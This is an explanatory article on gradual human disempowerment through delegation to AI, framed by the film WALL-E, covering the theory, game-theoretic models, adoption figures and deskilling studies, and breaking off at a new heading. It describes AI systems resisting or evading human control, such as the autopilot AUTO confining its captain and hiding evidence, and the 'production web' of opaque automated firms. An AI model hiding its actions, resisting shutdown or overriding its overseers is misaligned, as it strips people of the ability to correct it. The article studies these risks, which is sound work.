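# Gradual loss of human control through delegation to automated systems, and the "WALL-E" scenario

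## The scenario, its terms and its origins

Gradual disempowerment is the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, without artificial intelligence (AI) seizing power. People could hand one function after another to automated systems, usually for good reasons, until they can neither do without the systems nor direct them. The change might be too gradual for anyone to notice on any particular day. Writers have described versions of this scenario since the nineteenth century. Today, the usual picture of the result comes from *WALL-E*, Pixar's 2008 animated film.

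### The film

In *WALL-E*, the corporation Buy n Large has evacuated humanity from an Earth covered in rubbish, planning for robots to clean it up and everyone to return within five years. The cleanup failed, and by the year 2805 people have lived aboard one of the ships, the Axiom, for about 700 years. They ride in hovering chairs while robots bring them whatever they want, and they have grown so heavy and helpless that they can barely stand. McCrea is captain in name, but an autopilot called AUTO flies the ship. Andrew Stanton, the director, wanted McCrea to come across as unchallenged rather than stupid.

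A probe brings a plant back from Earth, which means that the planet can support life again. Placing the plant in a detector on board would send the ship home, but AUTO, the autopilot, tries to get rid of it. AUTO is obeying A113, a secret directive that the chief executive of Buy n Large recorded in 2110, when Earth was too toxic for anyone to return. Nobody has revised the directive since. When McCrea tries to overrule it, AUTO confines him to his quarters. He gets out, rises from his chair, activates a manual override and shuts AUTO down.

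The story differs from the research argument in two ways. First, AUTO has no ambitions of its own and follows an executive's order long after he has died and the reason for the order has gone. In the research argument, nobody has to give such an order, because people lose control through a great many separate decisions that nobody regards as decisions about control. Second, after seven centuries of human dependence, the captain takes back control in a few seconds with a switch. Researchers worry about cases where no such switch exists, or where using it would do too much harm.

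Regaining control does not restore lost skills, a further difficulty that the film's test audience seems to have sensed. After a screening, Stanton had the impression that half the viewers expected the passengers to die out once they were back on Earth. The filmmakers added an animated sequence to the end credits that shows the passengers coping.

### What the terms mean

*Delegation* is letting a system perform a task or make a decision that a person used to perform or make. Most delegation is harmless. *Dependence* is being unable to give up a system without a serious loss, regardless of who directs it. A patient on dialysis would soon die without the machine, but can still change the clinic or the schedule, or refuse the treatment. *Control* is the practical ability to set a system's goals, to challenge what it does and to change or stop it. A figurehead monarch has the comfort of a palace,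 a staff and a secure income, but has no control over the government and signs whatever it presents.

*Enfeeblement* is the loss of human skill, knowledge and confidence because machines do the work that maintained them. *Deskilling* is a narrower term for the measurable decline of a particular skill in people who stop practising it. A driver who can no longer find the way without satellite navigation has lost a skill but still picks the destination. People can also lose control of something nobody depends on. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, gives the example of computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

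Each of these conditions can occur without the others, so anyone who predicts gradual disempowerment has to explain why one would lead to the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their practical influence and will never have a realistic means of restoring it. Dependence alone does not qualify, nor does temporary delegation or a temporary interruption of control. By this standard, the passengers of the Axiom were not permanently disempowered, because the override still worked.

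There is some disagreement about what control means. The *International AI Safety Report* defines it as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. For example, a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry. Under this definition, AI can make people lose control by causing enough disruption, even if it gains no control itself and is far from superintelligent. Loss of control defined this broadly is old and common, as Chin and colleagues accept, so the definition alone cannot identify what would be new about AI.

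Their breakdown of control into parts is still useful. One requirement is a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention. McCrea could have intervened at any time using the override, but he lacked sensing. AUTO kept the directive secret and had another robot hide the plant, so McCrea did not know he had a reason to use the override.

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) adopts a philosophical distinction between *power over* and *power to*. One person has power over another to the extent that they can get the other to do what they would not otherwise do. *Power to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things, especially to build a flourishing life. Having power over people does not always disempower them. A good basketball coach, for example, decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Bales calls illegitimate power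 over others *domination*, even if nobody exercises that power. Losing the power to live a decent life is *incapacitation*. Bales adds *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

The Axiom's passengers have food, shelter and entertainment, so they would probably report few complaints about daily life. But they are thoroughly disenfranchised, and AUTO dominates them all along, even though it does not use force until the captain disobeys, because the ability alone counts as domination. Bales's terms therefore suit the gradual scenario, but the paper is about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. Bales mentions the other route, in which AI spreads so widely that people can no longer understand or shape what happens, but sets it aside.

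Policy documents make the same distinction between *active* and *passive* loss of control. In active loss, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown. In passive loss, as the *International AI Safety Report* describes it, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they stop checking because they trust the systems and nobody requires them to check. The report connects this with *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like. The film shows both kinds, with centuries of passive loss followed by a short active phase in which the machine resists because a human told it to.

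Passive loss of control has had much less attention. The 2025 report noted that researchers had studied it very little. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, mentions it in a footnote in the chapter on loss of control and refers the reader to a chapter on personal autonomy. That chapter discusses whether small losses of autonomy might add up across the economy and politics until society as a whole crosses some threshold. It calls this idea "highly speculative", and researchers lack methods for detecting or measuring such an effect. This is a fair description of the evidence for the scenario as a whole, but several of its parts have better support because experiments have found automation bias and fading skills.

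### From Butler to the present

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler applies the theory of evolution to machinery and argues that people are building their own successor as ruler of the Earth. He predicts that man will become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and will probably be better off for it, because the machines will need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring.

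Butler was at least half joking (one passage describes a fertile union between two steam engines), but the reasoning about mutual need is serious and has come back in modern form. Butler argues that machines will treat people well for as long as they cannot manage without them. Butler also saw that this protection lasts only until machines can reproduce on their own, and that people have every interest in helping them do so. The letter ends by demanding the destruction of every machine and says that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. That conclusion is too quick, because a society that cannot give up its machines depends on them but may still be in charge, like the dialysis patient.

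E. M. Forster turned the idea into fiction in "The Machine Stops" (1909). People live underground, each in a private cell, and the Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation at the touch of a button. They come to revere it. Nobody understands the whole Machine anymore, so when it begins to fail nobody can repair it, and its users die when it stops. The danger comes from lost knowledge rather than hostile intent, which makes the story closer to the research on enfeeblement than *WALL-E* is.

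The most quoted statement of the drift into dependence comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. *Why the future doesn't need us*, a 2000 essay in Wired by Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, reprinted the passage. It had troubled Joy when he read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and he learned who wrote it only when he turned the page. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but still saw some merit in the reasoning of the passage.

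The passage assumes that machines can do everything better than people can, and considers two cases. In the first, people let machines make the decisions. Kaczynski expects this to happen gradually, without a voluntary surrender or a revolt. People hand over more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make intelligently. By then, switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the second case, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else. This is *power concentration*, a small group gaining control at the expense of all others, and it differs from a future in which everybody loses control. Kaczynski thought that even a kind elite would reduce the rest of humanity to the status of domestic animals, an image Butler had used more cheerfully.

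The first case combines two separate reasons. People's inability to survive without the machines would make them dependent, but would not by itself mean they had lost control. They would lose control because they could not judge the machines' decisions and so could not sensibly overrule them. Whether people would become unable to judge the decisions depends on how well they can supervise a system that is better at the task than they are.

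Joy's essay also contains a less noticed early version of the current argument. It quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robotic industries in a free market to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Moravec thought that taxes on robot labour could support people in comfort, perhaps for a long while. In this account people lose out because the robotic industries outbid them, however skilled they are. Joy also took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who said of the prospect of humans merging with robots that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis seems to have found that reassuring, but later writers see it as a large part of the problem.

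AI researchers took up the enfeeblement side first. Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) compares humanity to passengers on an endless cruise run by machines. Each generation has had to learn how to run civilisation because nobody else could do it, and Russell worries that machines that can do it will remove the practical reason to learn. In 2020 Andrew Critch and David Krueger listed "human enfeeblement" among the ways AI might endanger humanity's long-term survival. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes it as one of eight speculative hazards. In the paper's account, know-how erodes as people delegate important functions to machines, and humanity ends up completely dependent and unable to govern itself, "not unlike scenarios in the film WALL-E". This account combines three conditions (lost know-how, dependence and lost self-government) that can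 each exist alone. An appendix sketches how they might be linked: organisations cede control to AI systems to keep up, and people become economically irrelevant, have little incentive to gain skills, and so have less control of the future.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished "decisive" from "accumulative" existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden takeover. In the accumulative kind, many smaller disruptions from AI interact and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until another shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. This account still ends in collapse, whereas life on board the ship in *WALL-E* is stable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) nevertheless groups Kasirzadeh's account with the gradual disempowerment argument as one new class of scenario, and identifies the class's shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption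 while people lose influence.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

The fullest version of the argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It rests on six claims, which in plain words are these:

1. People take part in large social systems, such as governments and economies, and these systems broadly produce what people want. Nothing in their nature guarantees it.
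2. Two things keep them on course. People steer them explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also serve people implicitly, because they cannot run without human work and thought. The implicit part is easy to miss, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.
3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, people's hold on them weakens in both respects, and the results may drift away from what people want.
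4. Some incentives already reward results that are bad for people. AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than humans have.
5. The systems are connected, so a failure in one makes failures in others worse. Wealth can buy influence over regulation, for example, and favourable regulation can create more wealth.
6. If the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme they could not even keep themselves alive.

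The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which Kulveit and colleagues illustrate with a cup of coffee. A consumer in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and the consumer has money mainly because he or she also does useful work. Nobody in this arrangement has to care about coffee drinkers. The system serves people as a side effect of needing their labour, so it would have no such reason to serve them if that need ended. Butler made a similar point about horses and dogs, but Kulveit and colleagues are writing about institutions and expect the mutual need to end.

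Nobody has seen a society without this implicit alignment, which explains why people might underrate the danger. But it also means there is no case that shows whether votes, laws and property rights would be enough to protect people without it, so the view that they would is hard to disprove. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states and economies have done terrible things even while they needed people, but argue that this need has at least limited the harm, since systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed.

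"Alignment" has a broader meaning in these claims than usual. In most AI research, a *misaligned AI* is one that pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to institutions, and mean only the degree to which a system gives people what they want, whether or not that is just. They conclude that making every AI system obedient would not be enough to prevent a gradual loss of human control. This follows from the third claim, because an AI that does exactly what an employer asks reduces the employer's need for workers as much as a disobedient one would, and probably more.

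They describe two degrees of the outcome. In *relative* disempowerment, people live well, perhaps better than now, but have less and less control. Their cultural example is many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In *absolute* disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs. Land and energy might become too expensive for them while entertainment stayed cheap. *WALL-E* depicts only relative disempowerment, because the Axiom supplies everything indefinitely and nothing on board competes with the passengers for space or energy.

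The film differs from the theory more in its lack of competition than in the switch. For Kulveit and colleagues, competition drives the process. Machines become more competitive than humans in nearly every role, so those who insist on keeping people involved lose to those who do not. (Critch and Russell's "production web", a story about automated companies that trade mostly with one another, works in a similar way.) The Axiom has no rivals, and learning to fly the ship would have required only effort from its passengers.

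The film's picture is entirely one of fading skills, which are not among the paper's six claims. Even a population of brilliant and energetic people would lose its leverage if machines did their jobs for less. Skills come up later in the paper, with the expectation that firms and individuals will stop investing in abilities that machines are about to take over. The heading therefore covers two arguments. In the enfeeblement argument, which runs from Forster through Russell to Hendrycks and Mazeika, people become unable to take charge. In the displacement argument, made by Moravec and by Kulveit and colleagues, institutions stop needing people. Either could be right without the other, although in the appendix by Hendrycks and Mazeika displacement contributes to enfeeblement.

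*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests another way they might meet. It examines the "situational" disempowerment of individual chatbot users, which it distinguishes from simple deference to a machine's advice and from the more permanent and structural kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If such teams win because they are efficient, while their output reflects human values less and less, important work could drift away from what people want even though humans still formally do it.

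Together, the two arguments form a chain. People and organisations hand over tasks because machines do them better or more cheaply. Without practice, they lose the skills those tasks require. Supervision weakens because supervisors know less and have less reason to doubt a system that is usually right. Workers and citizens lose leverage over employers and governments that need them less. These losses reinforce one another. For example, people with less income have less influence over the rules that might protect it. Finally, returning to human control becomes impossible, or so expensive that nobody tries, a state known as *lock-in*.

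The links may not occur strictly in order, because people could lose leverage before they lose skills, and some links have been measured far more than others. The last link determines whether the outcome is permanent. *WALL-E* leaves this link out by giving the captain a manual override that still works after 700 years.

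## Why people and organisations hand tasks over

Gradual loss of control begins with decisions that look sensible to the people making them. For example, an insurer's staff might spend 30 minutes assessing each claim. If a new system drafts the assessment in 1 minute and an employee checks it in 10, each claim takes 11 minutes instead. The insurer has lost no control, because the employee can still reject any draft. It lowers its premiums, and rival insurers lose customers until they buy a similar system.

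Once the rivals have caught up, the check takes ten of the 11 minutes. A faster system could save one minute at most, so insurers seeking further savings will turn to the check. One insurer starts checking only the large claims. Because the drafts are usually right, it saves a lot of money and appears to lose very little, and its rivals again have to match it or lose customers. The insurers have given up first tedious work and then supervision, though none of the managers had to want that outcome when they bought the system.

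### Four incentives, and some simpler motives

Kulveit and colleagues describe four incentives for firms to hand tasks over to AI systems. One is the competitive pressure that the insurers face. The researchers expect this pressure to extend well beyond routine work, because AI systems may eventually make better and faster decisions about investments and supply chains too.

Another reason is scalability. Training a human expert takes years, but a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, run it day and night, and update it far faster than people learn new skills. Investors therefore have a reason to prefer businesses that can grow this way, even if the system does each task no better than an employee would.

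Gaps in regulation also encourage employers to replace people with AI. An employer has to pay a minimum wage, meet safety standards and make social security contributions, and the state taxes the worker's income. Few comparable costs apply to an AI system that does the same job, which can make software the cheaper choice even where a person would do better work. Privacy law already covers some uses of algorithms in the European Union and California, so Kulveit and colleagues' term "regulatory vacuum" is too strong.

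The fourth incentive, anticipatory disinvestment, arises when firms and students cut back on training for tasks simply because they expect machines to take them over. Fewer people then have the skill, so employers need the machines more. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once said that medical schools should stop training radiologists. If they had stopped, hospitals would have come to depend on software to read scans, however well it performed.

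People also delegate without pressure from rivals. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), an MIT study of more than 20 companies, describes an engineering director called Mark who began by asking ChatGPT idle questions. Soon he was using it to rewrite his emails and summarise documents. Then he gave it the unit tests for his software, a necessary chore he dreaded, and part of an app outside his speciality. Many employers at first tried to prevent such use with firewalls and company-wide bans because they feared leaks of confidential data.

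Some managers have since pushed for more delegation. At the end of 2025 Meta wanted AI agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain engineering groups, according to internal documents described in TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. (An agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code.) A target like that rewards delegation whether or not it improves the work.

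### The production web

In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and Russell tell the story of a "production web", in which these incentives lead to disaster. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which read a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that they can let the assistants manage their staff directly. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including chief executives. One company adds an "engineer assistant" that can upgrade the management assistant.

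Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Productivity rises sharply and life improves in almost every country. Most workers who lose their jobs get generous severance pay, and some get enough to retire on. A few companies insist on keeping people in their operations, but they cannot match the prices of automated competitors. Eventually almost every company has either automated fully or closed.

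The automated companies tend to deal with each other because they can negotiate faster that way. Firms in materials, construction, utilities and freight begin to trade with robotic manufacturers that can build almost anything, until the group needs nothing from outside. They still supply everyone else with cheap goods. Their software learned its goals, a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status, by imitating human business leaders. Nobody can identify these goals by inspecting the software's parameters.

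Then the group gradually becomes harmful. Governments cannot work out how the companies make so much so cheaply, and auditors find no records that a person could follow. Board members cannot tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone is sure that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well protected and people depend on them to survive. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and even the oxygen in the air. People have to decide when and how to physically stop them. At best, a shutdown brings decades of hardship and possibly famine. At worst, there is a war, or people die out before they can organise a defence.

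Critch and Russell compare the later stages to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate. They also mention ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and then have to protect the trees.

No company in the story intends harm, and none of the software rebels. But the plot depends on two assumptions that Critch and Russell don't demonstrate. The first is that companies can run mines, power stations and building sites entirely without people. The second is that people will fail to agree on a limit during the years when they can see the automation happening and could still stop it. *TASRA*'s own example of harm without a responsible party, the "flash crash" of 2010, gives some reason for hope on the second. Trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US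 stock market within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage, and regulators then introduced rules to pause trading in a stock after a sharp fall. That failure was sudden and visible, though, whereas the production web goes wrong slowly, while its products are still cheap.

### A game with two firms

A simple game describes the competitive pressure more precisely. Two firms each choose whether to keep people in charge or delegate to AI. The payoffs are illustrative profits, with the first firm's listed first.

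| | Second firm keeps people in charge | Second firm delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm keeps people in charge** | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| **First firm delegates** | 13, 5 | 7, 7 |

If the second firm keeps people in charge, the first earns 13 by delegating and 10 by holding back. If the second firm delegates, the first earns 7 by delegating and 5 by holding back. Whatever its rival does, the first firm earns more by delegating, and the same is true of the second. Both therefore delegate and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if neither had delegated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Persuading either firm that joint delegation is a bad outcome will not help, because both may already know that.

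A penalty for delegating can change the result. A firm gains 3 by delegating if its rival keeps people in charge, and 2 if its rival delegates. Any penalty above 3 therefore makes delegating a losing move in both cases, so both firms keep people in charge, earn 10 each and never pay the penalty. If the penalty is between 2 and 3, each firm does better by doing the opposite of the other, so exactly one firm delegates in the stable outcomes. The penalty could be a tax, a fine, lawsuits or the loss of customers after a bad mistake.

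Firms that compete repeatedly may keep people in charge without an outside penalty. Suppose each does so for as long as the other does, and delegates forever once the other has delegated. A firm that delegates first gains 3 immediately (13 instead of 10) and then loses 3 in every later round (7 instead of 10). If one unit of profit in the next round is worth δ today (the discount factor), the later losses are worth 3δ/(1 − δ) today. They are at least as large as the immediate gain when δ is 0.5 or more, so firms that value future profit this much can both keep people in charge.

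This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing and neither knows which round will be the last. More capable AI could also make restraint harder to sustain. If a lone delegator earned 19 instead of 13, with the other payoffs unchanged, it would gain 9 immediately and still lose 3 in each later round, so restraint would require a discount factor of at least 0.75. New entrants also make restraint harder, since they have no history of cooperation to lose.

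Optimists can accept this reasoning but dispute the numbers. Suppose joint delegation pays each firm 12 instead of 7. Both firms still delegate, and both are better off than if they had kept people in charge. The same is true whenever joint delegation pays each firm more than 10, so these cases involve no dilemma. Most past automation probably had payoffs like these in the long run, as do the early years of the production web.

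The payoffs cover only the two firms, however. A joint payoff of 7 might simply mean that competition has passed the savings on to customers, who benefit from the firms' loss. Even when the joint payoff is 12, workers or the public might suffer from a loss of control that the figure doesn't include. Whether delegation is harmful therefore depends on who suffers from the loss of control, and on whether they feel the effects early enough to object.

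### How far delegation has gone

Many people use AI at work, but far fewer use it every day. Armstrong and Shah estimate that about half of American workers used it in January 2026. In Gallup's survey for the third quarter, 53% of US employees said they used it at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In computing and publishing, the share is above 60%.

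Software companies have gone much further. AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% by 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the share at the AI company Anthropic rose from less than 5% to 80%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's staff once wrote all their own code, then pasted in snippets from chatbots, and then let agents write and edit entire files.

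Those percentages show who typed the code, which is a poor guide to who is in control. Google's developers review what the AI writes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI research and development had not sped up significantly from end to end, and that humans remained involved even as AI automated parts of the work. According to Decrypt's account of the findings, about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a human to steer or contribute. A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements about speed are hard to reconcile, but both describe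 AI as assisting the scientists, not replacing them.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on who decides what. It covers about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as finished) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). Each instruction led to about ten actions, or about 16 when Claude also made most of the planning decisions.

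People who knew more about the task handed over more of it. An expert's instruction typically set off 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. So delegation by skilled people can reflect their skill. The analysis leaves out non-interactive use, where programs run the agent without a person in the conversation. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. People are likely to give the least direction in such use, so the 70% figure probably overstates their role across all uses.

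Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long an AI agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was around 45 seconds. The longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as many new users arrived. Because the growth did not jump when new models came out, Anthropic infers that the models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them. If so, delegation could go much further without any technical advance, because people come to trust the systems more.

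People also supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But the experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the interruption rate does not measure how many mistakes users missed.

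Harder tasks get less human involvement. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's interface for outside developers, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Part of the reason is that nobody wants to approve hundreds of steps. The insurers dropped their checks for much the same reason. Across all the agents' actions, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic cannot see what its customers do with the output.

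Armstrong and Shah also found workers outside software moving from doing tasks to supervising them. Some customer service staff, for example, now oversee a bot's conversations with customers instead of talking to customers themselves. But companies used the technology in very different ways, and Armstrong and Shah conclude that employers have a lot of discretion, even though many business leaders talk about AI as if its effects were outside their control. This counts against the idea that competition forces every step companies take. However, the companies were large employers at an early stage of adoption, when a firm can still hold back without losing its customers.

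### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of the idea of a race. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change much more slowly than inventions appear. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and ways of working around them, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between trying AI and relying on it. In 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but at most 3.5% of working hours involved its use.

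Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that firms have a commercial reason to pay for control, because a poorly controlled system makes expensive mistakes. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and supervising AI, and they doubt that companies gain much by skimping on safety. The self-driving car company Cruise lost its permits in California after an accident in 2023 and later shut down its robotaxi business, while its competitor Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded. In terms of the game, they believe customers, courts and regulators often impose a penalty larger than 3.

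The figures for 2026 fit the first argument in most of the economy. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, three quarters of American businesses do not use AI, and most employees who use it do not do so daily. The exception is software. The share of Google's new code generated by AI rose from a quarter to three quarters in less than two years, much faster than electrification spread. Programmers may be a special case, since they can test the output immediately and already work on computers. But the software industry also builds AI, so rapid change there could speed up change elsewhere.

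The software figures on control support Narayanan and Kapoor better than the speed of adoption does. Much as the two predicted, people have handed over most of the execution and kept most of the planning, even in companies that are enthusiastic about AI and free to delegate more. This division of labour will protect people only if supervisors check the work and can still tell good from bad. Their lower involvement in complex tasks is a reason to doubt that they will always check.

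A firm will pay for control that prevents mistakes that cost it money, and a crashed car or a failed software test gets its attention quickly. It has much less reason to pay when the harm falls on other people or takes years to appear. The decline of a profession's skills is one such harm, because each employer can save on training and hope to hire people trained elsewhere. Slow diffusion does not give firms a reason to correct for this, though it does give governments and professions time to act.

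## How skills fade when machines do the work

The insurance staff who once spent 30 minutes assessing each claim now spend 10 minutes checking a draft. They get less practice at assessing claims, and people who stop practising a skill usually get worse at it. Their employer may not notice the decline while the system works.

Delegation can damage skill in three ways. An experienced assessor may gradually forget how to value a damaged roof. A trainee who joins after the system arrives may never learn. An assessor who still knows how may lose confidence, or stop making the effort, and accept the system's draft. The remedy depends on which of these has happened. Practice can restore a forgotten skill, but a trainee who never had it needs years of training, while someone who has only lost confidence might recover after a few weeks without the system.

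*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, considers deskilling the most visible of the harms it describes, because people start to do worse on assessments they used to pass. It is also the simplest to remedy in principle, by having people practice the skill again. When a trainee never learned the skill, there is no earlier score to compare with, so the missing skill is much easier to overlook.

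### An illustrative model

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the losses differ. Let skill run from 0 (none) to 1 (expert), and suppose that

next year's skill = 0.9 × this year's skill + 0.1 × the share of the work still done by hand.

An expert who does everything by hand keeps a skill level of 1, since 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. If a machine does 80% of the work, the share done by hand is 0.2, and the expert's skill level falls to 0.92 after one year, 0.85 after two and 0.67 after five.

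| Years | Expert, 20% by hand | Newcomer, 20% by hand | Newcomer, all by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.88 |

If h is the share of the work a person does by hand and s is their starting skill, their skill after t years is h + (s − h) × 0.9ᵗ. Everyone's skill therefore moves towards h, and the skill of a newcomer who does 20% of the work by hand never rises above 0.2.

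For the first few years, an office that automates in this way still has people who can spot a bad assessment or take over when the system breaks down. The office loses most of its skill when they retire, even though no individual's skill has declined dramatically. After five years, their successors have a skill of 0.08, compared with the 0.41 they would have had without the machine.

In the model, people forget as fast as they learn, and all practice is equally useful. In reality, some skills last for decades, and people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. But the gap between generations arises because experts start with a stock of skill that newcomers lack, so it does not depend on the exact numbers.

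### Doctors and pilots

The best-known evidence of experienced workers losing skill to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancers. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. Doctors used the software on some days and worked without it on others.

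In the three months before the software arrived, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without it. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

AI may not have caused the whole drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and the mix of patients changed. Busier doctors may have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long they spent inspecting each bowel.

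The number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review that is sceptical about deskilling, finds this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Detection also fell by 15 percentage points among the five female doctors but by less than three among the 14 men. With groups this small, the difference between the sexes may mean nothing, but it suggests that a few doctors account for much of the overall drop.

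Even if AI was the cause, the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten their skills, because they had almost 28 years of experience on average and still did nearly half of their examinations without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. If so, they still had the skill but were not fully using it.

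A Norwegian trial supports this reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was measurably better or worse at the end than at the start.

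The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software by their final test, whereas the Polish doctors were still switching between working with and without software. Pedersen and colleagues infer that deskilling may be temporary. But some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14). The group had also gained about 17 months of experience on average by then, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Measuring polyps by eye is also less reliable than confirming adenomas in a laboratory.

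Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. So far, the medical evidence gives more reason to worry about lapses of attention than about permanent forgetting. But these studies lasted from a few months to a few years, so they provide little evidence about the effects of decades of use.

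Airline pilots have long used automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 of them to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and handle the controls, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Casner and colleagues had not tested these pilots before they used automation, so the results cannot show how much skill each had lost. The results suggest, however, that practised movements last better than the thinking needed to take over from a machine.

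### People who are still learning

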